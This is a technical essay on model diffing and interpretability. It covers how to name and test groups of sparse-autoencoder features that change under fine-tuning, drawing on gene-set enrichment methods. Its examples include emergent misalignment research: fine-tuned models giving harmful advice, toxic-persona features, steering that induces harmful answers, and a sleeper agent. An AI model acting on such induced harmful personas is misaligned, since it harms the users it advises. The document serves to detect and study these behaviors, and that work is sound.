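The links between groups should depend on the members that changed, not on all members. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared members by the number of distinct members in the two groups combined. Villain speech and threats share 28 of their 62 features (45%), but 11 of their 16 increased features (69%). Villain speech and fictional dialogue share 42% of all their features but 79% of the increased ones. With a cut-off of 50%, a map based on all members would show three separate findings, while one based on increased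 features would show a single cluster. After a ranked-list test, the leading-edge subsets can replace the increased features.

A map is probably the best default for a few hundred feature groups, because it discards nothing and doesn't require a hierarchy or a model of the noise. MGSA or elim can then help choose the group that represents a large cluster, though the cluster still needs a name.

### From features to written hypotheses

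In current work on language models, another language model usually does both the merging and the naming. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe such a pipeline in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. It works on text that the compared models have written, not on their activations:

1. Run both models' answers through a third "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a dictionary of 65,536 features.
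2. For each feature, compute the share of answers in which it is active on at least one token, and subtract one model's share from the other's.
3. Take the 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring differences below 3 percentage points.
4. Have a language model write a new label for each of them, using ten texts that activate the feature and ten that do not.
5. Give the new labels and example texts to a language model, which condenses them into at most ten hypotheses.
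6. Have a judge model check every answer for each hypothesized property, and compare how often the two models show it.

Only the reader model needs a dictionary, so the pipeline also works on commercial models whose activations are not public. But it can detect only changes that show up in the sampled answers.

To test whether the top features reflect known differences, the researchers used film descriptions sorted by genre and 500 chat answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 compared the top five feature labels with the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. A simple baseline, in which GPT-5 read both sets of texts and described the main difference in one sentence, scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

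The features were no more accurate overall than direct reading, and the comparison may have favored them. The judge was told to use the closest match when a text listed several items, so the five labels could have had five chances to match, while the single sentence from direct reading had one. The scores also cover only the labels of individual features, so they don't measure how well the summarizing step works.

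The clearer advantage is the amount of text that language models have to process:

| Comparison | Feature pipeline | Language models only |
|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million tokens | 25.3–27.5 million |
| Fine-tuned model against its base | 0.7 million | 1.3–1.7 million |
| Special system prompt against none | 7.4 million | 13.3–15.4 million |

The saving is largest with many models because the pipeline can reuse each answer's features in every comparison. With one fine-tuned model and its base, the saving is only about twofold. In the comparisons between two sets of answers, the share of answers distinguished by at least one hypothesis was also similar to the baselines' or slightly lower.

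Jiang's team counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge found a difference of more than 1 percentage point. That threshold is low for 1,000 answers per model. If the true rate of a property were 20% in both models and the two samples were independent, the measured difference would exceed 1 point in the expected direction about 29% of the time. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the noise, but probably not enough to make 1 point convincing.

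A fluent name can also misdescribe a real difference. The fine-tuned model in the comparison was LLaVA-Next, made by training the chat model Vicuna to handle images. One verified hypothesis was that its answers appeal to common knowledge more often than Vicuna's, in ways that imply consensus. The researchers' summary of the same comparison instead lists "nonsensical artifacts like 'everybody' or 'nobody'", and their example is a refusal followed by a stray sentence that begins with "nobody". These are probably two names for the same features, but a developer would respond differently to a rhetorical habit than to a glitch.

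### What language models do with random gene lists

Geneticists have tested naming more directly by giving language models gene lists with no theme. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, asked five models to name gene sets and rate their confidence from 0 to 1. The instructions allowed a model to decline by answering "system of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of 0.

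For 60% of 1,000 real GO gene sets, GPT-4's name was closer in meaning to the official name than to 95% of all GO terms. For another 13%, the name matched a broader concept. GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the sets made of random genes, while the other four models named such sets much more often.

Ordinary enrichment analysis found no significant term for 73% of the random sets, which seems worse than GPT-4. The other 27% got false results, although a false discovery rate of 5% should allow them for only about 5% of such sets. This suggests a problem with the test's settings, possibly the background list. Enrichment also returned significant terms for nearly all sets that mixed real members and random genes equally, but this is less of a failure because half of each set does have a common function.

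Language models can also improve on the top enrichment result. For one cluster of 16 interacting proteins, the term with the lowest p-value was for pancreatic juice secretion, because the cluster contained three of that term's five genes. GPT-4 instead named a type of protein complex that marks other proteins for destruction. Its explanation connected all 16 proteins to these complexes, but four of them only indirectly, so the name fits the cluster less well than the count of 16 suggests.

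*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a fact-checking step in which GPT-4 breaks its answer into claims and looks each one up in biological databases, excluding the database that the gene set came from. Of 15,903 claims about 1,106 gene sets, the checks supported 84% and refuted 8%. Most of the rest had no clear verdict. Checking improved the names only slightly, with 76.9% of them among the closest 10% of candidate terms, compared with 74.5% without it.

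Checking claims one by one can't establish that a theme is real. Six genes on a list may take part in cell division, but that isn't evidence of a theme if a random list of the same length would contain as many. The same applies to a summarizer's list of features, even if every label is correct.

In a newer study, confidence ratings barely changed as noise increased. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, asked GPT-4o for up to five functions for each of 4,146 GO gene sets, gradually replacing the real genes with random ones. Average confidence fell only from 0.75 with no random genes to 0.69 when all were random. At every noise level, GPT-4o proposed at least 99% of the maximum number of functions.

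This seems to contradict the 87% refusal rate, but the models and instructions differed. Hu's team asked for one name and gave the model a way to decline, while Tan's team asked for up to five functions. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither result shows how a current model would behave. An analyst has to test the exact model and prompt in use.

Tan's team also developed a statistical test for the proposed functions. It compares embeddings of the descriptions to check whether genes in the set are closer to the function than other genes are. It supported 83.2% of the functions proposed for real sets, 43.2% for half-random sets and 6.4% for fully random sets. The same idea would work with feature labels, to check whether the changed features are closer to a theme than unchanged active features are. As with groups built from the changed features, the theme should be proposed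 using one half of the prompts and tested on the other half.

### Giving the summarizer random features

The gene studies suggest a simple control for feature pipelines, which is to run the summarizer on lists that have no theme related to fine-tuning:

1. Draw 50 random lists of 200 active features, matched to the real list by firing frequency.
2. Label the random features in the same way, with example texts from the same answers. If the summarizer normally sees the size of each feature's change, copy the sizes from the real list so that they don't reveal which list is real.
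3. Run the summarizer on all 51 lists with identical instructions, and count how many lists produce fluent themes and how many themes each list produces.

If the real list yields nine themes and the random lists yield seven on average, nine fluent themes mean very little. A theme that many random lists also produce, such as "step-by-step instructions", probably reflects the prompts or the dictionary.

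The reverse does not hold, because each random list can produce an odd theme that no other list shares. A fairer comparison uses the best-supported theme from each list, much as Mootha's team compared the highest score from every shuffle. Suppose a rater who doesn't know which list is real finds that 24 of the 200 features in the real list fit its best theme, and that none of the 50 random lists reaches 24. The p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Correlated features can make this p-value too small, as in other tests that draw features at random, so the comparison checks the summarizer but doesn't replace the group test.

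The analyst can also run the themes from random lists through the judge. A few may describe real differences by luck, but most should fail. If a third of them pass at a threshold of 1 percentage point, the threshold is too low. If the summarizer names a theme for almost every random list, the analyst can add an explicit "no common theme" option and run the control again. Testing the summarizer on lists in which half the features are random would show how much noise it tolerates, which matters because real lists of changed features also contain many irrelevant ones.

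### Keeping the evidence with the name

A short name leaves out most of what the tests found, including the direction of the change. Hu and colleagues give the example of a set of genes that slow the breakdown of a type of fat, officially named "negative regulation of triglyceride catabolic process". GPT-4 called it "lipid metabolism and trafficking", which is broader and omits that the genes slow a process. The five worst matches to official names that the team lists come from several models, and all five official names begin with "negative regulation".

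A feature label such as "refusing a request" is the same whether the feature became more or less active, so a summarizer that sees only labels can't determine whether refusals increased. A program should fill in the direction of each change from the change scores, and the summarizer should get increased and decreased features as separate lists.

Jiang and colleagues ask the summarizer to return the feature numbers behind each hypothesis, which model shows more of the property, and the size of the difference. That is a good basis for a record, but the size is the largest difference among the cited features. If one feature differs by 20 points and nine others by 4, the hypothesis is listed with a difference of 20. The median difference and the number of features would represent the features more accurately.

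For the cluster around villain speech, a complete record could look like this (the last two values are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theme | Speaks like a fictional villain, mostly in threats |
| Direction | More active in the fine-tuned model |
| Group result | 15 of 50 active features increased, 2.5 expected |
| Enrichment | 6, or 5.3 after adjusting for firing frequency |
| Changed members | The numbers and labels of the 15 features |
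| Overlapping groups | Threats (11 shared increased features), fictional dialogue (15) |
| Change per increased feature | Median of 4 points in firing frequency, largest 20 |
| Best theme on random lists | Equal or better support in 0 of 50 |

The phrase "mostly in threats" comes from comparing the group's changed and unchanged features. Of the 15 that increased, 11 concern threats, compared with 17 of the 35 that did not. A summarizer given only the 15 could miss or exaggerate this difference, so it should receive both lists. The difference is too small to be reliable with so few features (a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.095), so "mostly in threats" only describes these 15 features and is not a second finding.

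Keeping the member list also lets the analyst correct a name without repeating the whole analysis. If four of the 15 features later turn out to respond to any quoted speech, the analyst can check whether the other 11 still support the theme.

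## Testing whether a theme describes behavior

Even a carefully tested theme such as villain speech describes only the model's features. An enrichment test doesn't use the model's answers, and the features' extra activity may have little effect on later layers.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports a case in which features became more active without a corresponding change in behavior. The researchers took 23 features that could make a model harmful when used for steering. For each feature, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 documents, out of a million from the web, that activated the feature most strongly. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in 8 of them it was among the 200 features whose activation rose most.

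They then measured behavior for three of the features by training models on documents rewritten as tidy answers to prompts. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were harmful, and the model that reached 4.6% was incoherent in 32% of its answers. When GPT-4o-mini used the documents as inspiration for new question-and-answer pairs, models trained on those pairs gave up to 10.8% harmful answers and few incoherent ones. The targeted features rose in both cases, so a list of rising features might not distinguish a harmful model from one that is mostly incoherent.

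### How genomics tests methods without knowing the answer

Biologists have a similar problem when they compare enrichment methods. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* notes that the field has no accepted gold standard and that agreement between methods doesn't prove they are right.

One way to test a method is to run it on data from diseases that have their own entry in a pathway database. *Down-weighting overlapping genes improves gene set analysis* collected 24 such datasets. For samples from Alzheimer's patients, for example, a good method should rank the "Alzheimer's disease" pathway near the top. *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank* uses this benchmark but notes that the expected pathway isn't always the most relevant one, because the database lists genes implicated in the disease, and their expression may not change much.

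A method that flags almost everything can also score well on the benchmark. *Comparative study on gene set and pathway topology-based enrichment methods* ran seven methods on 36 datasets. CePa GSA gave the expected pathways the lowest p-values, but it also marked 67% of all pathways in the database as significant on average, while the other six methods marked between 1.5% and 8.9%. A summarizer that reports "harmful advice" for every fine-tuned model would also score well on a test set of harmful models.

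Geistlinger and colleagues replaced the single expected pathway with a relevance score for every gene set, fixed before the analysis. They multiplied each score by a weight that falls from nearly 1 at the top of a method's ranking to 0 at the bottom, then divided the sum by the total for a perfect ranking. PADOG did best, significantly better than GSEA and CAMERA but not significantly better than the simple over-representation test, which uses a two-by-two table (p = 0.85). This is some reassurance for analysts who start with that test, at least if they mainly need a ranking.

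A firmer test is to plant a known change in the data and check whether a method finds it. In *Gene set analysis methods*, Mathur, Rotroff and colleagues (2018) started from real measurements of 424 prostate samples. They removed the existing signal but kept the correlations between genes, then added an artificial change to one known gene set. They varied the size of the change and the share of genes affected, and measured how often each method found the set and how often it reported other sets. Simulations can be tuned to favor a particular method, as *SetRank* warns, but keeping the real correlations makes this one more realistic than most.

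### Steering with persona features

Steering can test directly whether features affect the answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the ten features that controlled harmful behavior in GPT-4o came from a selection with several stages:

1. The researchers ran GPT-4o and nine harmful fine-tuned versions of it on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose, averaged over the nine versions, and kept the top 1,000.
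2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical size of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 features that produced the most harmful answers.
3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that controlled harmful behavior most strongly.

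GPT-4o graded how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Refusals, incoherent text, obvious satire and off-topic answers had separate categories. The strongest feature, a "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

Choosing ten features out of 1,000 by their scores exaggerates their effects somewhat, because some of them will have scored well by luck. Subtracting the features from the harmful models is a better test of whether they contribute to those models' behavior, and this did reduce harmful answers. But the researchers chose to keep ten, so we can't infer from that number how many of the 1,000 rising features affect behavior.

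The ten features ranked between 10th and 573rd by how much they rose, with an average rank of 229. If rank within the 1,000 were unrelated to the steering effect, the average would be about 500, and an average as low as 229 would occur about once in 1,000 times. The size of a feature's change therefore helped somewhat to predict its steering effect here, although no correlation appeared in the four open models of the data attribution study. Candidates in that study came from only the top 200 features, which makes a correlation harder to see.

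The ranking step does not need prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When the researchers instead ranked features on 100 examples from each training dataset, the toxic persona feature and the three most clearly sarcastic features ranked between 45th and 73rd. Two of the other six features fell outside the top 1,000. The steering step still needed a behavior to grade, and researchers who don't know what to look for could take one from an enrichment theme.

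### What the falling features have in common

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, tested the 1,000 features whose activation fell most by adding each one back to the harmful models at a strength of 0.4. The feature that had fallen most was also the most effective, and restoring it brought both harmful and incoherent answers below 1% in every harmful model. This feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and OpenAI interprets it as the model's normal assistant persona.

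The ten most effective features ranked from 1st to 950th, and seven of them concern answering questions or giving advice. The post describes this as a sign that bad-advice training suppresses the helpful assistant persona. However, it does not report how many of the 1,000 features concern answering or advising, and an enrichment test requires that background share.

If 10% of the 1,000 labels fit the category, the chance of seven or more matches among ten random features would be about one in 100,000. At 30%, the chance would be 1%, and at 50%, 17%. A high share is plausible because the 1,000 features are the ones that fell most when researchers trained a helpful assistant to give bad advice. The category also came from reading the ten labels, which makes a match more likely. A language model could settle the question by sorting all 1,000 labels with no indication of which ten worked. The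 steering result for the top feature doesn't depend on this count.

In the post, adding back many of the falling features could also make a harmful model behave well, but subtracting them from the original model did little to make it harmful. An analyst who tested a falling group only in the base model could therefore wrongly conclude that it had no effect. Adding the group back to the fine-tuned model is the more relevant test.

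### How often a random feature works

The data attribution study provides the missing comparison for rising features. In each of four open models, the researchers read the labels of the 200 features that changed most in each direction. Most labels had nothing to do with harm and described things like prompt structure or particular tokens. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model whose labels mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal. Of the 126 candidates, 25 (about 20%) made an ordinary model give coherent harmful answers.

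For comparison, they steered with 50 random features from the same lists of 200. In three of the models, the average rates of harmful answers at each feature's best strength were:

| Model | Chosen by label | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The labels clearly helped, since the random features had also changed strongly in fine-tuning but passed the test less often. The team tried extra strengths for promising features, which gave the features chosen by label a slight advantage, but probably one too small to explain the gap. Still, four out of five features with a suitable label failed the test, so an analyst who reports a theme because its labels look right faces similar odds of being wrong.

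Steering can also work with a feature that fine-tuning hardly affected. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for advocating lethal force ranked 200th among rising features after training on bad legal advice and 4,063rd after bad medical advice, and it fell after training on bad security advice. Adding the feature to the ordinary model still made 12.5% of answers harmful. So inducing a behavior with a feature doesn't show that fine-tuning produced the behavior through that feature. Removing the feature's change from the fine-tuned model comes closer to testing this, and can give a different result from adding the feature to the ordinary model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, removing the changes in the features that most strongly caused harm didn't reliably eliminate it across all three kinds of training.

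### Steering a whole group

Testing one feature at a time can miss an enrichment theme, because the theme may consist of many small changes. Suppose a group has 50 features and the change in each one raises the log-odds of a villainous answer by 0.04. If the rate is normally 2%, one feature raises it to 2.08%, a difference too small to detect in a few hundred answers. If the effects add up, all 50 together raise it to 13%. In the GPT-4o study, no single feature matched any harmful model's mixture of behaviors, which is another reason to test groups.

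Bricken and colleagues saw a group effect in their sleeper agent, which stopped repeating its line only when they switched off at least ten related features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports another in Qwen3 1.7B, involving three features labeled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three turned recipes and instructions for changing a tire into sentence templates filled with placeholders.

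Part of that difference may come from the size of the intervention, because three features together move the activation almost twice as far as one. To test this, the researchers tried 50 random directions, scaled to move the activation as far as the three features did. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features (9.7%) and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions (0.25%). Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although the answers all came from the same six prompts and so are not fully independent.

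The damaged recipes also show why a group test must include unrelated tasks. Suppressing a "philosophy" group could have a large effect because the model needs those features to write at all. Common checks for incoherence can miss such damage. In some settings, detectors for loops and unusual lengths reported no breakdown even though word variety had fallen to a third of normal.

In the same experiments, a feature's label sometimes stopped describing its effect when the steering strength changed. Without steering, Qwen disclaimed being human or having feelings in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Moderately strengthening the self-disclaimer feature made some answers sound like a contemplative philosopher instead, and strengthening it further eliminated the disclaimers. A group test should therefore use changes close to those that fine-tuning caused.

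One way to do this is to run both models on the same text and, at every token, remove the group's change from the fine-tuned model's activation:

h′ = h_ft − Σ (f_j^ft − f_j^base) d_j, summed over the features j in the group

Here h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation, f_j is the activation of feature j in each model, and d_j is the feature's direction in the frozen dictionary. The formula resets the group's features to their base-model values and leaves everything else at that layer unchanged, including the part of the activation that the dictionary can't reconstruct. It requires running both models during generation but doesn't require choosing a strength.

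A reset also suits features whose effects depend on context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and measured how next-token probabilities changed. Few features had the same effect everywhere. For instance, features that help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt raise the probability of a different word each time. Adding a fixed amount of such features to every token could have scattered effects even if the group matters a lot, so an analyst should measure whether the model still performs the task after a reset.

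The most useful control is a set of random groups of features from outside the theme. Each group should have as many features as the theme, with similar firing frequencies and changes, and resetting it should move the activation about as far as resetting the theme does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same principle to a set of directions extracted before any harmful fine-tuning. It describes a random control with the same number of dimensions as mandatory, because overlapping features can make an intervention affect more than its target.

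### Predicting answers to new prompts

Researchers can also test a theme without using the model's internals, by checking whether it predicts differences between the two models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* did this for themes from two pipelines. One adapted Jiang and colleagues' feature pipeline. In the other, a language model read pairs of answers, listed the differences, and summarized clusters of similar differences. Both pipelines generated themes from 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers tested the themes on 500 others.

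For each new prompt, a judge model saw both answers in random order and decided which one fitted the theme better, or that neither did. The judge did not know which model the theme was supposed to describe. The researchers then calculated two numbers:

frequency = prompts on which the judge chose an answer / all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which it chose the predicted model / prompts on which it chose an answer

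Three language models also rated each theme's abstraction from 1, for specific words or punctuation, to 5, for broad behavior. Both pipelines detected that a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The text-based theme mentioned tables that organize information and scored 3.0, while the feature-based one mentioned pipe and hyphen characters and scored 1.33. A low-scoring theme can still be correct, but a reader may not realize that extra pipe characters mean extra tables.

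The clearest results came from a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. The last column is the share of prompts on which the judge chose the predicted model minus the share on which it chose the other:

| Theme for the fine-tuned model | Pipeline | Accuracy | Frequency | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Text | 100% | 3.4% | 3.4 points |
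| Gives potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident or simplified solution | Features | 96.5% | 17.2% | 16.0 points |
| Gives much shorter answers | Text | 94.2% | 82.6% | 73.0 points |
| Makes up facts | Text | 71.3% | 39.1% | 16.7 points |

Ranking themes by net difference alone would put harmful advice last, although it is the most important theme for safety. It would also make the second and fourth themes look almost equal, despite their very different accuracy. Frequency and accuracy are more informative when reported separately, as long as the reader considers the counts. A frequency of 3.4% is 17 prompts out of 500. Getting all 17 right by guessing would be extremely unlikely, but the true accuracy could still be as low as about 80%.

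Only the text-based pipeline reported the drop in average answer length, from 496 tokens to 68. The feature-based pipeline counted whether a feature was active anywhere in an answer, and there may not be a single feature that represents length. It did mention shorter answers for another model, so it doesn't always miss them. Counting tokens would have found the change in both cases, and any comparison of two models should include simple measurements like this.

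A difference in length this large can also give unrelated themes high accuracy. If one model's answers are seven times as long, a judge will probably find more examples, caveats and transitions in them. An accuracy well above 50% is therefore weak evidence for a specific theme until the analyst checks how themes from random feature lists score on the same answers.

Both pipelines missed the planted behavior in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed suitable for revealing it. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from both the fine-tuned and base models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models, so the prompts had not brought out the behavior.

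They suggest that access to the model's activations might have revealed the assumption. That is plausible, since narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces in the activations even on unrelated text. A theme found inside the model can therefore be correct and still fail to predict the answers to ordinary prompts. Before rejecting such a theme, the analyst should test both models on prompts designed to bring out the behavior.

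### A sequence of checks

Held-out prediction should come first because it takes the least work and tests what most readers want to know. The analyst writes the theme as a sentence that a judge can check, such as "threatens or gloats like a fictional villain", and collects both models' answers to 500 prompts that were not used to find the theme. Suppose the judge sees this behavior on 40 of the 500 prompts, a frequency of 8%, and attributes it to the fine-tuned model on 36 of those 40, an accuracy of 90%. If the judge had seen it on none of the 500, the behavior could still occur on up to about 0.6% of such prompts, so testing for a rare but dangerous theme requires more prompts or more targeted ones.

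Group steering comes next. In this invented example, 8% of the fine-tuned model's answers sound villainous, compared with 1% of the base model's. Resetting the villain speech group lowers the rate to 3%, while resetting 50 matched random groups gives rates between 5% and 11%. The villain speech reset removes five of the seven percentage points between the models. No random group lowers the rate as much, so the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The analyst should also confirm that ordinary answers remain correct and varied after the reset.

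The random groups take most of the time. In the data attribution study, generating and judging 240 answers at one steering strength took 40 to 90 minutes for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 3 to 5 hours for Gemma 3 27B. At that speed, 50 random groups would take 33 to 75 hours for a smaller model and 150 to 250 hours for the larger one, even with only 240 answers per group. This is feasible for two or three important themes but not for every significant group.

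The two checks can disagree. If the theme predicts new answers but resetting the group changes nothing, the theme can still be a valid description of behavior, and the model probably produces that behavior through other features or layers. If adding the group's change to the base model causes villainous answers but the fine-tuned model never gives any, the analyst has found something the model could do under other conditions, and should report it as a possible risk rather than a change in behavior.

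Planting a known behavior and checking whether the pipeline finds it tests the groups, the statistics and the summarizer together. The analyst fine-tunes several models, each on ordinary data mixed with examples of one behavior, and fine-tunes other models on the ordinary data alone. Someone who doesn't know which model is which runs the full analysis. The analyst then counts how often the right theme appears and how many themes the pipeline reports for models with nothing planted. Using both counts prevents the pipeline from scoring well by reporting everything, as CePa GSA did with pathways.

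An analyst can vary the share of training examples that show the behavior, much as Mathur's team varied the strength of its planted signal. The GPT-4o study suggests a useful range, since its toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while harmful answers first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A pipeline that reports a theme at 5% has detected a real internal change, but the held-out check should still show no difference in behavior.

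The planted behaviors should include some that affect many features slightly, such as a more formal tone, and some that appear only on rare prompts, such as the assumption about the user's gender. Each behavior requires its own training run, so there will be few of them. A pipeline that recovers eight of ten could have a true recovery rate between 44% and 97%. That range is narrow enough to rule out a very poor method but too wide to choose between two good ones.
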